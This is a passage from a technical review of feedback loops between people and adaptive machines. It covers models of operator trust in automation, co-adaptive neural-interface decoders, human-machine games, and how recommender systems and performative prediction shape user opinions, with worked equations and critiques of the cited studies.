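With equal gains, T* equals r, so trust matches the machine's reliability. With gains of 0.1 and 0.3, long-run trust in a machine that works 90% of the time averages 0.75, which would be right for a machine that works 75% of the time. This equilibrium is stable, but the operator trusts the machine too little.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, derive the same formula differently. In their model, the operator keeps two running totals, adding a fixed amount to one after each success and a different fixed amount to the other after each failure. Trust is the success total divided by the sum of both totals. As the totals grow, each new event changes trust less, so trust settles, whereas constant gains would keep it fluctuating around its average.

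They tested the model on 39 people who had supervised simulated drones for 100 trials. Given each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, it predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simplified version of Lee and Moray's model, which used only the drones' performance, had an error of 0.101. However, the new model assumes that the machine's ability never changes, so the modeled operator would take a long time to notice if a software update made the drones worse after a thousand trials.

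Yang and colleagues measured the asymmetry directly. Seventy-five people tried to recognize pictures, received advice from an imperfect program, and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on how the person had done, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The largest drop came when wrong advice had led someone to abandon a correct answer.

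These figures overstate the difference in gains, because trust that is already high has further to fall than to rise. At a trust of 70, a failure would lower trust 2.3 times as much as a success would raise it, even if the gains were equal. The final ratings are better evidence that the gains differ. Trust ended at 57, 74 and 82 for programs that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, below the true reliability in each case. If we read the scale as a probability and assume that trust had settled after 40 trials, the formula gives a failure gain about 1.4 to 2 times the success gain.

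### Distrust that preserves itself

In the table, the operator sees how the automation performs on every trial. Suppose instead that he works by hand whenever his trust falls below 0.6, and that he can't see how the automation would have performed while it is off. In the last column, the failure lowers his trust to 0.59, so he switches the automation off. His trust then stays at 0.59 because he never sees the nine successes that would have restored it.

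Every level of trust below 0.6 is now an equilibrium, because nothing happens there to change it. Sooner or later, chance failures will lower his trust below 0.6, and it cannot recover. In this version of the model, he therefore stops using even a machine that works nine times in ten.

In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who has stopped using automation may return to it. His belief about the automation's capability moves towards its true capability while he can see it work, and drifts back to his initial belief while he can't. His trust gradually follows this belief, and his self-confidence changes by a similar rule. He switches from manual to automatic control only when his trust exceeds his self-confidence by some threshold, and switches back only when his self-confidence exceeds his trust by the same amount.

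Suppose an automation has a capability of 0.9, its operator's self-confidence stays at 0.7, and the threshold is 0.1. If he initially rated the automation at 0.6, the system is bistable. His trust settles at 0.9 while he uses the automation and at 0.6 while he works by hand, and neither level gives him a reason to switch. A bad enough spell of faults can therefore move him permanently from using the automation to working by hand. If his initial rating had been 0.85, using the automation would be the only stable state, because after a bad spell his trust would drift up past 0.8 and he would try it again.

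Designers can help operators regain trust in repaired automation by letting them watch it when it isn't in control. Gao and Lee contrast radar, which air traffic controllers can observe even when they don't rely on it, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only by using it. In their simulations, operators tended to return to a repaired automation if they could see it working and to stay with manual control if they couldn't. Gao and Lee suggest this difference may explain why trust recovered poorly in the 1992 plant, while people in other experiments returned to repaired automation without delay.

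The evidence for the trap is weak. Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people running a simulated juice plant, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. However, they had chosen the parameters partly to fit the same data. More importantly, every trial began under automatic control, so all the operators could see how the automation performed even if they distrusted it. The parameter that sets how fast beliefs drift back without new information made almost no difference to the fit. The experiment therefore could not have detected the self-preserving distrust that appears in the simulations.

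High trust could preserve itself in a similar way. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. An operator who has stopped monitoring will miss some failures, and those failures can't lower his trust. Both experiments support the claim that higher trust reduces monitoring, but not the claim that missed failures then keep trust high.

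### Machines that respond to trust

A machine that can estimate an operator's trust can also try to adjust it. Akash, McMahon and colleagues tested this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), using an online game in which participants searched 15 buildings per mission. On average, half the buildings contained gunmen. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Participants did not know that the robot was right 70% of the time.

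The robot's explanations had three levels of transparency. The lowest gave only its finding and recommendation, the middle one added a bar showing the danger its sensor had detected, and the highest also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to estimate a model in which trust and workload are hidden states, each either low or high. The program estimated trust from whether people followed the robot's advice and workload from how long they took to answer. It updated both estimates during the mission and used them to choose the level of transparency. When the estimated probability of high trust was close to 1, the versions that put most weight on correct decisions showed the thermal images so that people could catch the robot's mistakes.

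This is negative feedback. Raising trust was the wrong goal because of the game's penalties. When the robot reports no gunmen, there is still a 30% chance that it is wrong, so light armour takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A person with only the robot's recommendation to go on should therefore wear heavy armour even when the robot reports no gunmen.

Akash and colleagues then tried the adaptive versions on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Constant high transparency produced the best decisions but slow responses, and constant low transparency did the reverse. The adaptive versions fell between these two on both measures, so they did not beat the best fixed setting on either. With one of them, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency, but more slowly. Designers could therefore use adaptation to choose how much speed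 to give up for accuracy.

The model's "trust" is also hard to tell apart from agreement with the advice, because people followed the advice 98% of the time in the high-trust state and rejected it more than 99% of the time in the low-trust state. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to missions in which transparency never changed, then used it to change transparency from one building to the next. They acknowledge that the switching itself may affect people.

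### How much people differ

A controller also has to know how quickly a particular person's trust changes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers used a switched-linear model, which has one linear equation for when the robots do better than expected and another for when they do worse, so trust can rise and fall at different rates.

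Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups by comparing how persistent their trust was under the two equations. They called 59.2% ambivalent, with roughly similar persistence under both. Another 32.6% were pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8.2% were optimistic, with the opposite pattern. These percentages match groups of 29, 16 and 4, which would put four people in the optimistic group and 49 in total, not 51.

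When the researchers tested the models on a second session, the single model for the whole population had a larger worst-case error than any of the group models. This comparison favours small groups, because the worst error among four people tends to be lower than the worst among 49. Two of the group models also had lower worst-case errors than the models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently in the second session, which would mean that even a model fitted to one person can go out of date quickly.

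The fitted equations are a poor guide to where trust settles. For most people, trust kept between 90% and 100% of its value from one time step to the next, but the researchers had ruled out anything above 100%, so the fit isn't evidence that trust is stable. The resting level is also very sensitive to this percentage. With the same steady input, raising it from 99.7% to 99.8% raises the resting level by 50%. In the pessimistic group's equations, better performance directly lowers trust, which may mean that the performance measure missed what those participants cared about.

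Guo and Yang found a similar spread. Most of their 39 participants followed the model, but some had trust that swung widely, and four almost always reported very low trust. Averaging those four with a satisfied operator would misrepresent both. A controller tuned to the average person would have the same problem, because an intervention that corrects a typical user's overconfidence could make a pessimist stop using the machine. Williams and colleagues leave it to future work to build a system that uses such estimates to guide trust.

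All these experiments were short. Yang and colleagues' 40 trials took most people about nine minutes, and even the plant experiments lasted only three days. The machines also did not learn from their operators. Akash's robot changed what it displayed, but its advice stayed 70% accurate throughout. If a machine improved by learning from the people who used it, r in the formula for T* would depend on trust. An operator who switched such a machine off would then prevent the learning it needed to become reliable enough to regain his trust.

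## When the person and the machine both learn (2013 to 2026)

Unlike the machines in those trust experiments, a neural interface learns from its user. It records signals from the brain or the muscles, and a program called a decoder turns them into movements of a cursor, a robotic arm or a prosthesis. The user watches the result and learns to produce better signals, while the decoder adjusts to the user's signals.

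Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, gives reasons for having both the person and the decoder learn. Recorded signals differ between people and can drift within minutes, so a fixed decoder goes out of date. But an adaptive decoder isn't enough on its own. In one study of 168 beginners using scalp electrodes, 22% never gained efficient control, even though the decoder adapted to them. Passivity can't guarantee stability here because a muscle signal and a cursor exchange no energy, so researchers have had to model the learning itself.

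### Two learners correcting one error

In a simple linear model, the user wants the cursor to reach a target τ and produces a signal u, which the decoder converts into a cursor position y:

u = E·τ

y = D·u

E is the encoder, the user's way of turning an intention into a signal. With many signals E and D are matrices, but with one signal and one direction of movement each is a single number. If the target is at 1, the cursor lands at D·E, and tracking is perfect when D·E = 1. Each side tries to lower its own cost:

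user's cost = (1 − D·E)² + λ·E²

decoder's cost = (1 − D·E)² + λ·D²

The first term is the tracking error, which both costs share. The second penalizes effort, meaning strong signals from the user or high amplification by the decoder. After each attempt, the user changes E and the decoder changes D by gradient descent, in proportion to the slope of their own cost, at rates α and β respectively.

Take the case without a penalty. Suppose that E and D are both close to 1 and the cursor stops short of the target by a small gap g. The user raises E by about 2αg, the decoder raises D by about 2βg, and both changes carry the cursor further. The next gap is therefore about

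g(t+1) = [1 − 2(α + β)]·g(t)

| User's rate α | Decoder's rate β | Next gap relative to the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | Settles |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Settles |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | Swings grow |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Settles |

A negative number means the cursor overshoots. Either learner would settle if the other did not adapt, but when both learn at a rate of 0.6, they each correct the same error and the overshoot grows. The gap closes only if the sum of the two learning rates, α + β, is below 1.

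E = 2 with D = ½ tracks just as well as E = D = 1, so closing the gap doesn't determine E and D individually. The effort penalty stops the pair from drifting between such solutions, which nothing else would correct. If λ is between 0 and 1 and learning is slow enough, the pair is bistable, and E and D settle together at either √(1 − λ) or −√(1 − λ). In the negative case, the user pushes left to go right and the decoder reverses the signal. If λ exceeds 1, the effort penalty outweighs the benefit of accuracy, and the only equilibrium is E = D = 0.

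The penalty costs some accuracy, since the cursor now stops at 1 − λ instead of 1. It also changes the limits on the learning rates. Linearizing the equations around either equilibrium shows that the pair settles if both rates are below 1 and

(1 − α)(1 − β) > (1 − 2λ)²·αβ

Madduri works out the case λ = ½, where the right-hand side is zero and neither learner's limit depends on the other's rate. The cursor then covers only half the distance to the target. At λ = 0.1 it covers 90%, but each learner's limit again depends on the other's rate. A user who learns at 0.4 can work with a decoder rate of up to 0.70, while one who learns at 0.8 needs a decoder rate below 0.28. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a decoder rate of 0.5 is safe without knowing how fast the user learns.

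### Whether the decoder should adapt at all

*A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) treated the user and the decoder as two controllers working on one task. In its simulations, learning went better when the decoder's updates took into account that the user was changing too.

Two years later, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argued that under certain assumptions the decoder need not adapt. However the two learners adapt, the result is an encoder and a decoder, and performance depends only on that pair. An engineer could therefore compute the best pair in advance, install its decoder, and keep it fixed while the user learns the matching encoder. Co-adaptation could equal the resulting performance but not exceed it.

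This approach requires the engineer to solve the optimization, to know what the user is trying to achieve, and to know which encoders a person can learn. Merel and colleagues assumed that the user wants to minimize squared error. They penalized encoders that would change the natural pattern of neural activity too much. Without a limit on signal strength, the best encoder would have required neurons to fire infinitely fast. In experiments with a prosthesis simulator, people could learn encoders to match a fixed, optimized decoder.

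The proof concerns only the end point, so adaptation might still help a user reach it sooner. It also assumes that the noise in the signals is known and constant. If the electrodes drift, the best decoder changes too, possibly within a day.

Müller and colleagues (2017), as Madduri describes their work, modelled two linear learners that shared one measure of error and each estimated the other's parameters. The learners could stall or fall out of step, and they performed best at intermediate learning rates. In an experiment where people tracked a target with a mouse, the decoder's learning rate also had to lie within a certain range for good performance. Research on brain implants is consistent with these results. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a 2023 review, reports that completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, whereas adapting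 it occasionally lets skill develop much as it does with a fixed decoder.

All these models assume the machine has access to the user's goal. De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, dropped this assumption and had both the simulated user and the interface maximize efficiency, the share of the user's movement that affects the device. If a movement has a component of 3 that moves the cursor and a component of 4 at right angles that does not, its efficiency is 3²/(3² + 4²), or 0.36. The user repeats efficient movements more often, and the interface shifts towards the movements the user makes most.

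In De Santis's simulations, an adaptive interface did better than a static one. This doesn't contradict Merel and colleagues, who compared co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder for a known task. De Santis's model needed an extra term to keep the simulated user's movements varied. Without it, the user might learn to move only along a single line, which is perfectly efficient but useless for reaching a target anywhere else on the screen.

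### A game with several places to settle

The user and the decoder in the linear model want nearly the same thing. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when a person and a machine have partly conflicting goals. They ran three online experiments, each with 20 different people. Participants moved a mouse or a finger sideways to choose a number h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The machine chose a second number, m, which they could not see. The bar's height showed the person's cost:

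c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine had a different cost:

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number. For a fixed m, the slope of the person's cost is h − m/3 + 2/15, so that cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. For a fixed h, the slope of the machine's cost is m − h, so that cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2.

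The person can do better by taking the machine's reaction into account. If the machine always matches h, replacing m with h in the person's cost gives

c_H = (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

This is lowest at h = 0.2, and the machine responds with m = 0.2. Game theorists call this a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the person leads and the machine follows. The table also includes two other outcomes, explained below, and the point that would suit the person best.

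| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each anticipates the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which here meant closing a fraction α of the gap between m and h at each step. Participants played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α, in random order. When α was 0, the machine stayed at −0.2 and people settled near the Nash point. When α was 1, the machine matched every movement immediately and people settled near the Stackelberg point. The bar shows only the effect of the person's own movement when the machine is still, but it also shows the effect of the machine's response when the machine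 adapts quickly. People who are only trying to shorten the bar therefore end up leading the game, even though they don't know they are playing one.

In the linear model, by contrast, the rates determined whether the pair settled but not where. The same would have been true here if people had also used gradient descent, because changing the rates doesn't move the points where both slopes are zero. The result is somewhat less striking at the slow end, where the experimenters had set the machine to its Nash value in advance, so only the person's half of the equilibrium could vary.

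In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule, m = L·h, and adjusted the slope L according to how the person reacted. It played pairs of 20-second trials that differed only in a small constant added to m. It estimated the person's reaction by dividing the change in h by the change in m, then chose the L that was best against that reaction. The person adjusted to the new slope, and the process repeated ten times. In theory, L should rise from 1 to about 1.35, where each side's expectation of the other is correct. The slopes shifted significantly in that direction, but the change in the actions was not significant. The shift favoured the person, so the machine made its own position worse by modelling its opponent more carefully.

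In the third experiment, the machine no longer tried to model the person. It played two slightly different slopes, measured which gave it the lower cost, and moved L that way. A person who keeps the bar as short as possible against the rule m = L·h will choose

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

At L = 1, h is 0.2, the Stackelberg point. As L falls, h also falls, reaching zero at L = 5/11. The machine's number is then zero too, and its cost is at its minimum.

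After ten rounds, people's actions had moved significantly from the Stackelberg point towards the machine's optimum, and Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference between the machine's final costs and the lowest possible cost. Failing to find a difference among 20 people does not show that the costs were equal, and the final slopes still differed significantly from 5/11.

This loop settles at a point that is worse for the person than where they started. Moving left or right from there only makes the bar taller, yet the person's cost at this point, the machine's optimum, is 0.096. That is 20% more than at the start, though still less than at the Nash point. The machine can move people there because they respond so reliably. Someone who stayed at 0.2 would at first have a higher cost, 0.112. But the machine's best slope against a person who never moves is 1, so it would return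 to matching them and their cost would fall to 0.080. Participants had little chance of discovering this, because sessions lasted only 10 to 14 minutes and they could see neither the machine's number nor its goal.

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, used similar methods to find the person's optimum instead. Here both sides share the cost ½h² + ½m², but only the person can see it. The machine first holds m at some guess, say 0.4, and the person settles at h = 0. The machine then switches to m = h + 0.4. The person now minimizes the cost by moving to h = −0.2, which brings m to 0.2, and the machine takes 0.2 as its next guess. Each round halves the error in m, although the machine never learns what the cost is.

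The method worked consistently with 80 people in this version and with 60 in versions where one or both sides controlled two numbers. Participants had to pass attention checks, and, as in the earlier experiments, the researchers had told them what to minimize. Outside a laboratory, people may not be minimizing any single quantity, or may change what they minimize as they go. Together, the two studies still show that a machine can steer a person using only data on their actions, and that the machine's objective determines who benefits.

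### A cursor driven by the forearm

Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues applied the two-learner model to a working interface in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Fourteen people without known motor disorders wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and used their muscles to make a cursor follow an unpredictably moving target. Each completed 16 five-minute trials. The decoder started every trial with random settings. About every 18 seconds, the system calculated which settings would have worked best over the preceding stretch and moved the decoder 25% of the way towards them in the slow version, or 75% in the fast version. The researchers also set the penalty on the decoder's effort at either 100 or 1,000 and used two sets of starting values.

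| What the researchers varied | What the model suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's learning rate | Learning too fast can prevent settling | Tracking improved less with the fast decoder |
| Penalty on the decoder's effort | The user's effort rises as the decoder's falls | It rose, but by less than the decoder's fell |
| Decoder's starting values | Different starts can lead to different equilibria | No effect on tracking, and slight effects on the final encoders and decoders |

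With the fast decoder, users' estimated encoders also changed less during a trial, and the combined behaviour of user and decoder stayed further from the ideal for accurate, stable tracking. Madduri suggests that the decoder changed too quickly for people to match. The model could not have predicted which rate would be too fast, because nobody knew the users' own learning rate. The researchers chose the two rates after piloting three, of which only the fastest harmed control. They could not look for the lower limit that Müller's work implies, because the main experiment tested only two rates.

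The prediction about effort is more specific. If the user's penalty is λ_U and the decoder's is λ_D, setting the slopes of both costs to zero gives

E/D = √(λ_D/λ_U)

A tenfold increase in the decoder's penalty should therefore raise the user's effort by a factor of about 3.2 relative to the decoder's. As predicted, users put in more effort when the decoder amplified their signals less, but many didn't fully compensate and let the cursor move more slowly. When the decoder amplified more, participants responded in roughly three ways. Some relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some worked as hard as before and moved it faster, and the rest did a bit of both. The model's cost function has no term for speed, so it can't represent the choice between less effort and more speed.

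The penalty had no significant effect on tracking error. This only weakly supports the model, because the researchers had picked penalties they expected to leave tracking unaffected. Taken literally, the equations predict some loss of accuracy. The cursor should fall short by √(λ_U·λ_D), and a tenfold increase in the penalty would roughly triple that shortfall. The effect may have been too small to notice.

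Influencing effort without harming performance could be useful in rehabilitation. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), a University of Washington announcement, quotes Sam Burden, a senior author of the study, on interfaces that could elicit muscle activity that is hard to get by instruction. Designers of such interfaces need to know how the person is changing, which the experiment measured only indirectly.

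### A changing user or changing conditions

The researchers knew the decoder's settings but had to estimate the user's encoder. For each window of about 20 seconds, they used linear regression to find the encoder that best predicted the user's muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors. They interpreted changes in this estimate from one window to the next as the user adapting.

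In June 2026, Waggoner objected in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the interpretation does not follow. The problem is identifiability, or whether the data can single out one explanation. The decoder changes between windows, which changes how the cursor moves and therefore which errors the user sees. The regression estimates the encoder from those errors, so its result depends on the conditions as well as on the user.

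To prove that different users can produce identical estimates, Waggoner constructs two systems. In the first, the user has a fixed encoder E*, so the signal is always u = E*·x, where x stands for everything the user is reacting to. In the second, the encoder changes over time, u = (E* + Δ)·x, but the changes Δ satisfy a condition in every window. With a single signal, the condition is

sum of u·x = E* × sum of x²

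Regression estimates the encoder by dividing the first sum by the second, so it returns E* for both users. For example, one user might respond to every error with a gain of 1, while another uses a gain of 1.2 in the first half of each window and 0.8 in the second. If the errors are equally large in both halves, the regression gives 1 for both users. A change can also stay hidden if two variables in x rise and fall together, because the user could switch from reacting to one to reacting to the other without affecting the estimate.

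The construction makes a changing user look fixed. For the 2026 experiment, the opposite mistake matters more: a fixed user can appear to change. Waggoner asserts that this can happen but doesn't construct a case. It can't happen with a perfectly linear, noise-free user whose conditions vary enough, because regression would recover E* every time, but a small departure from that ideal is enough. Suppose a user responds in proportion to the error, up to a maximum signal of 1. The estimated gain is 0.5 while errors are around 2, and rises to 1 once the decoder has improved and errors are around 1, even though the user has learned nothing. Tracking errors did shrink during the real trials, so this effect could account for some of the apparent adaptation.

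Some evidence that people learned doesn't depend on the regression. Participants tracked better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Both halves contained the same eight decoder conditions, and the decoder started from scratch in every trial, so the improvement must have come mostly from the participants. But it doesn't show what they were trying to minimize or how fast they learned, which a designer would need to include in the model.

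Waggoner's main remedy is to add random probes, small changes to the decoder that depend on neither the user nor the decoder's own learning, so the researchers know what caused the resulting cursor movements. If the same probe, at the same size of error, produces a different response late in a trial than early on, the user has changed. The user with the limited signal would respond the same way both times. The probes have to be large enough to stand out from the noise in the muscles, but small enough that users don't begin adapting to them.

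In their second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues used a simple probe: the machine added a constant to its number and measured how far the person moved. They also knew what each person was trying to minimize, because they had set the task. Researchers who work from chat logs usually have neither advantage. Waggoner also suggests longer experiments that reset the decoder less often, which might separate a user's brief adjustments from lasting changes in skill.

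## Systems retrained on the people who use them (2018 to 2026)

A neural decoder adapts to one person within minutes. Recommender systems for news feeds and video sites usually adapt more slowly, by learning from records of what many people chose. These records are hard to interpret because they contain only people's reactions to what the system showed them. Retraining on the records also changes what the system shows next.

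### One reader and one news feed

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced this loop to one reader and one recommender. They first posted the model in 2018. The reader has an opinion o on a single issue, between −1 and +1, and each article takes a position a, either −1 (against) or +1 (in favour). After each headline, her opinion becomes

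o(t+1) = p·o(0) + m·o(t) + n·a(t)

This is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current one and the article's position. The weights p, m and n stand for prejudice, memory and news, and they add up to 1. She clicks on the headline with probability

½ + ½·o(t)·a(t)

A reader at 0.6 therefore clicks on 80% of the articles on her side and 20% of the others. The recommender tracks the click rate for each side and usually shows an article from the side with the higher rate. In a small share s of cases, it shows one from the other side to keep collecting data on both.

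The gap between the two click rates, 80% and 20%, equals her opinion, 0.6. Her clicks therefore show which way she leans. The recommender responds by showing her more articles from that side, and these make her opinion more extreme, which widens the gap and produces more clicks. Clicking doesn't itself change her mind in this model, because she absorbs every headline whether she opens the article or not. An even mixture of articles would therefore favour neither side, and her preference for agreeable news distorts her opinion only because the recommender acts on it.

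If one side keeps the higher click rate, her opinion settles on average at

o = [p·o(0) ± n·(1 − 2s)] / (p + n)

with a plus sign if articles in favour win and a minus sign if articles against win. The table uses weights from one of the simulations by Rossi and colleagues (p = n = 0.15, m = 0.70), for a reader who starts at 0.30.

| Share s from the less-clicked side | Opinion if "in favour" wins | Click rate | Opinion if "against" wins | Click rate |
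|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77.0% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 63.5% | −0.15 | 54.5% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50.0% | 0.15 | 50.0% |

With s at 5% or 20%, the loop has two stable states, so a few chance clicks early on can lead a reader who was mildly in favour to settle on the opposite side. Readers with a strong prejudice have only one stable state. If p is 0.20, n is 0.10 and s is 5%, only readers who start between −0.45 and 0.45 can end up on either side. The opinion never grows without limit, because the reader's original view keeps pulling on it.

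More randomness makes opinions milder but reduces clicks. For a reader with no initial leaning, the shift in opinion is proportional to 1 − 2s and the gain in clicks to (1 − 2s)², so halving the shift removes three quarters of the extra clicks. A platform that measures success in clicks has little reason to add randomness. Rossi and colleagues derived these results from equations and simulated readers, and did not fit the weights to real readers.

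### When repeated retraining settles

Most recommenders fit a model with many parameters and refit it when new data arrive. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when repeated refitting stops changing the model. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him more interest, which makes default more likely.

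Let θ be the model's parameters. Each θ produces a different population of data, because people react to it, and retraining finds the parameters with the lowest loss (a measure of error) on that population. The result depends on three constants:

- ε is the population's sensitivity. When θ changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units, where the shift is the average distance that data points have to move to turn one population into the other.
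- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when either θ or a data point moves by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, its minimum curvature. The slope changes by at least γ for each unit that θ moves, so a large γ pins the best parameters down firmly.

If two versions of the model are one unit apart, the populations they produce differ by at most ε. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βε, which moves the best parameters by at most βε/γ, an upper limit on the loop gain. If this limit is below 1, which means ε < γ/β, every retraining brings the two versions closer together, and the model converges to a single stable equilibrium.

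The simplest case has one number to predict. Suppose a video service predicts how many hours of football a viewer will watch each week, and recommends football accordingly. Left alone, he would watch μ hours, and each predicted hour leads him to watch another ε hours. If the service minimizes squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. Retraining sets the next prediction to what he has just watched:

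θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

The table starts from a prediction of zero, with μ = 1.

| Retraining | Prediction at ε = 0.5 | Prediction at ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

The equilibrium is μ/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.5 this is 2 hours, and each retraining halves the distance to it. At ε = 1.2 it is −5 hours, which is impossible, and it is also unstable because each retraining increases the distance from it by 20%.

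At ε = 0.5 the service eventually predicts perfectly, but the viewer watches twice as much football as he would have without it. Someone who saw only the service's data would find no errors and so have no reason to look for a problem.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this equilibrium from the forecast that minimizes error when people's reactions are taken into account. If a forecast of 50% + θ gives an event a true chance of 60% + θ/4, retraining settles on a forecast of 63.3%, which is correct. But a forecast of 70% has the lowest expected squared error, although the true chance is then only 65%. The higher forecast makes the event less uncertain, which lowers the expected error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. A system that optimized accuracy through the whole loop would therefore be rewarded for making people more predictable. The two solutions are close if outcomes respond only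 weakly to forecasts and the loss is strongly curved.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that fits a traffic app. If the app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays empty. The app then predicts an empty road, drivers return and it jams, so the forecast alternates forever. The theorem also does not cover the recommender modelled by Rossi and colleagues, because expected clicks rise in a straight line with the share of articles from the favoured side. A straight line has no curvature, so γ is zero, and two resting states are possible.

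*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. In the one-number case, this can stabilize predictions that people react against. If each predicted hour reduces their viewing by 1.2 hours, training on the latest round alone makes the swings grow by 20% a round, while giving the last two rounds equal weight makes them shrink by about 23%. When people follow the prediction with ε = 1.2, no weighting of old and new data stops the growth, because every round pushes in the same direction.

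The theorem also assumes that earlier models have no lasting effect on people, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That may be reasonable for loan applicants, who are mostly different people each year. But a person whose tastes or opinions have changed may react differently to the same feed, and then the data depend on every earlier version of the model as well as the current one.

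### Users who push back and platforms that plan ahead

The reader in the 2018 model cannot resist the influence of content. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) assume that content affects only people who click on it, so users can protect themselves by not clicking. When a user ignores a recommendation, her opinion drifts back towards its original value.

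Suppose a user starts firmly against an issue, at −1, and the platform always recommends content at +1. Each new opinion is a weighted sum of her original opinion (0.3), her current one (0.3) and the content (0.4). If she always clicks, she ends up slightly in favour, at 0.14. If she clicks less and less until she stops, she returns to −1. Alternatively, she can cut back only when her opinion has moved by more than some tolerance, which adds negative feedback on her side of the loop. With a tolerance of 0.2, she ends up no higher than −0.8 and can still use the platform.

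It requires the user to notice that her opinion has moved. It would also fail if, as Rossi and colleagues assumed, headlines influence people who don't click. The proofs hold the recommendation fixed while the user adapts, and only the simulations include a platform that learns.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated many users at once. Users could like a video, dislike it or do neither, and their watch times varied. They had no direct contact, but the recommender favoured videos that were popular with others. Populations that began neutral were more likely to become polarized, while those that began polarized did not become more so. Viral content reduced polarization, presumably because it gives people with different histories the same videos to watch. Personalization and popularity can therefore have opposing effects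 on polarization, which a model of one user cannot show.

A platform might also plan ahead instead of reacting to past clicks. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, gave the platform an explicit objective to minimize over an unlimited future. For one user and one topic, with opinions measured from where they would settle without the platform, the cost at each moment is

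K·x² − E·x·u + U·u²

where x is the user's opinion and u the position of the recommended content. E rewards engagement, which is high when content and opinion point the same way. K penalizes extreme opinions and U penalizes forceful recommendations. For any given x, the cheapest recommendation is u = E·x/(2U), which leaves a cost of

(K − E²/4U)·x²

If K exceeds E²/4U, extreme opinions raise the platform's cost, and its best policy keeps opinions stable. When K and U are both 1, the threshold is E = 2. At E = 3 the cost is −1.25x², a gain that quadruples when an opinion becomes twice as extreme, so the platform benefits from making opinions more extreme. The model sets no limit on how extreme they can become.

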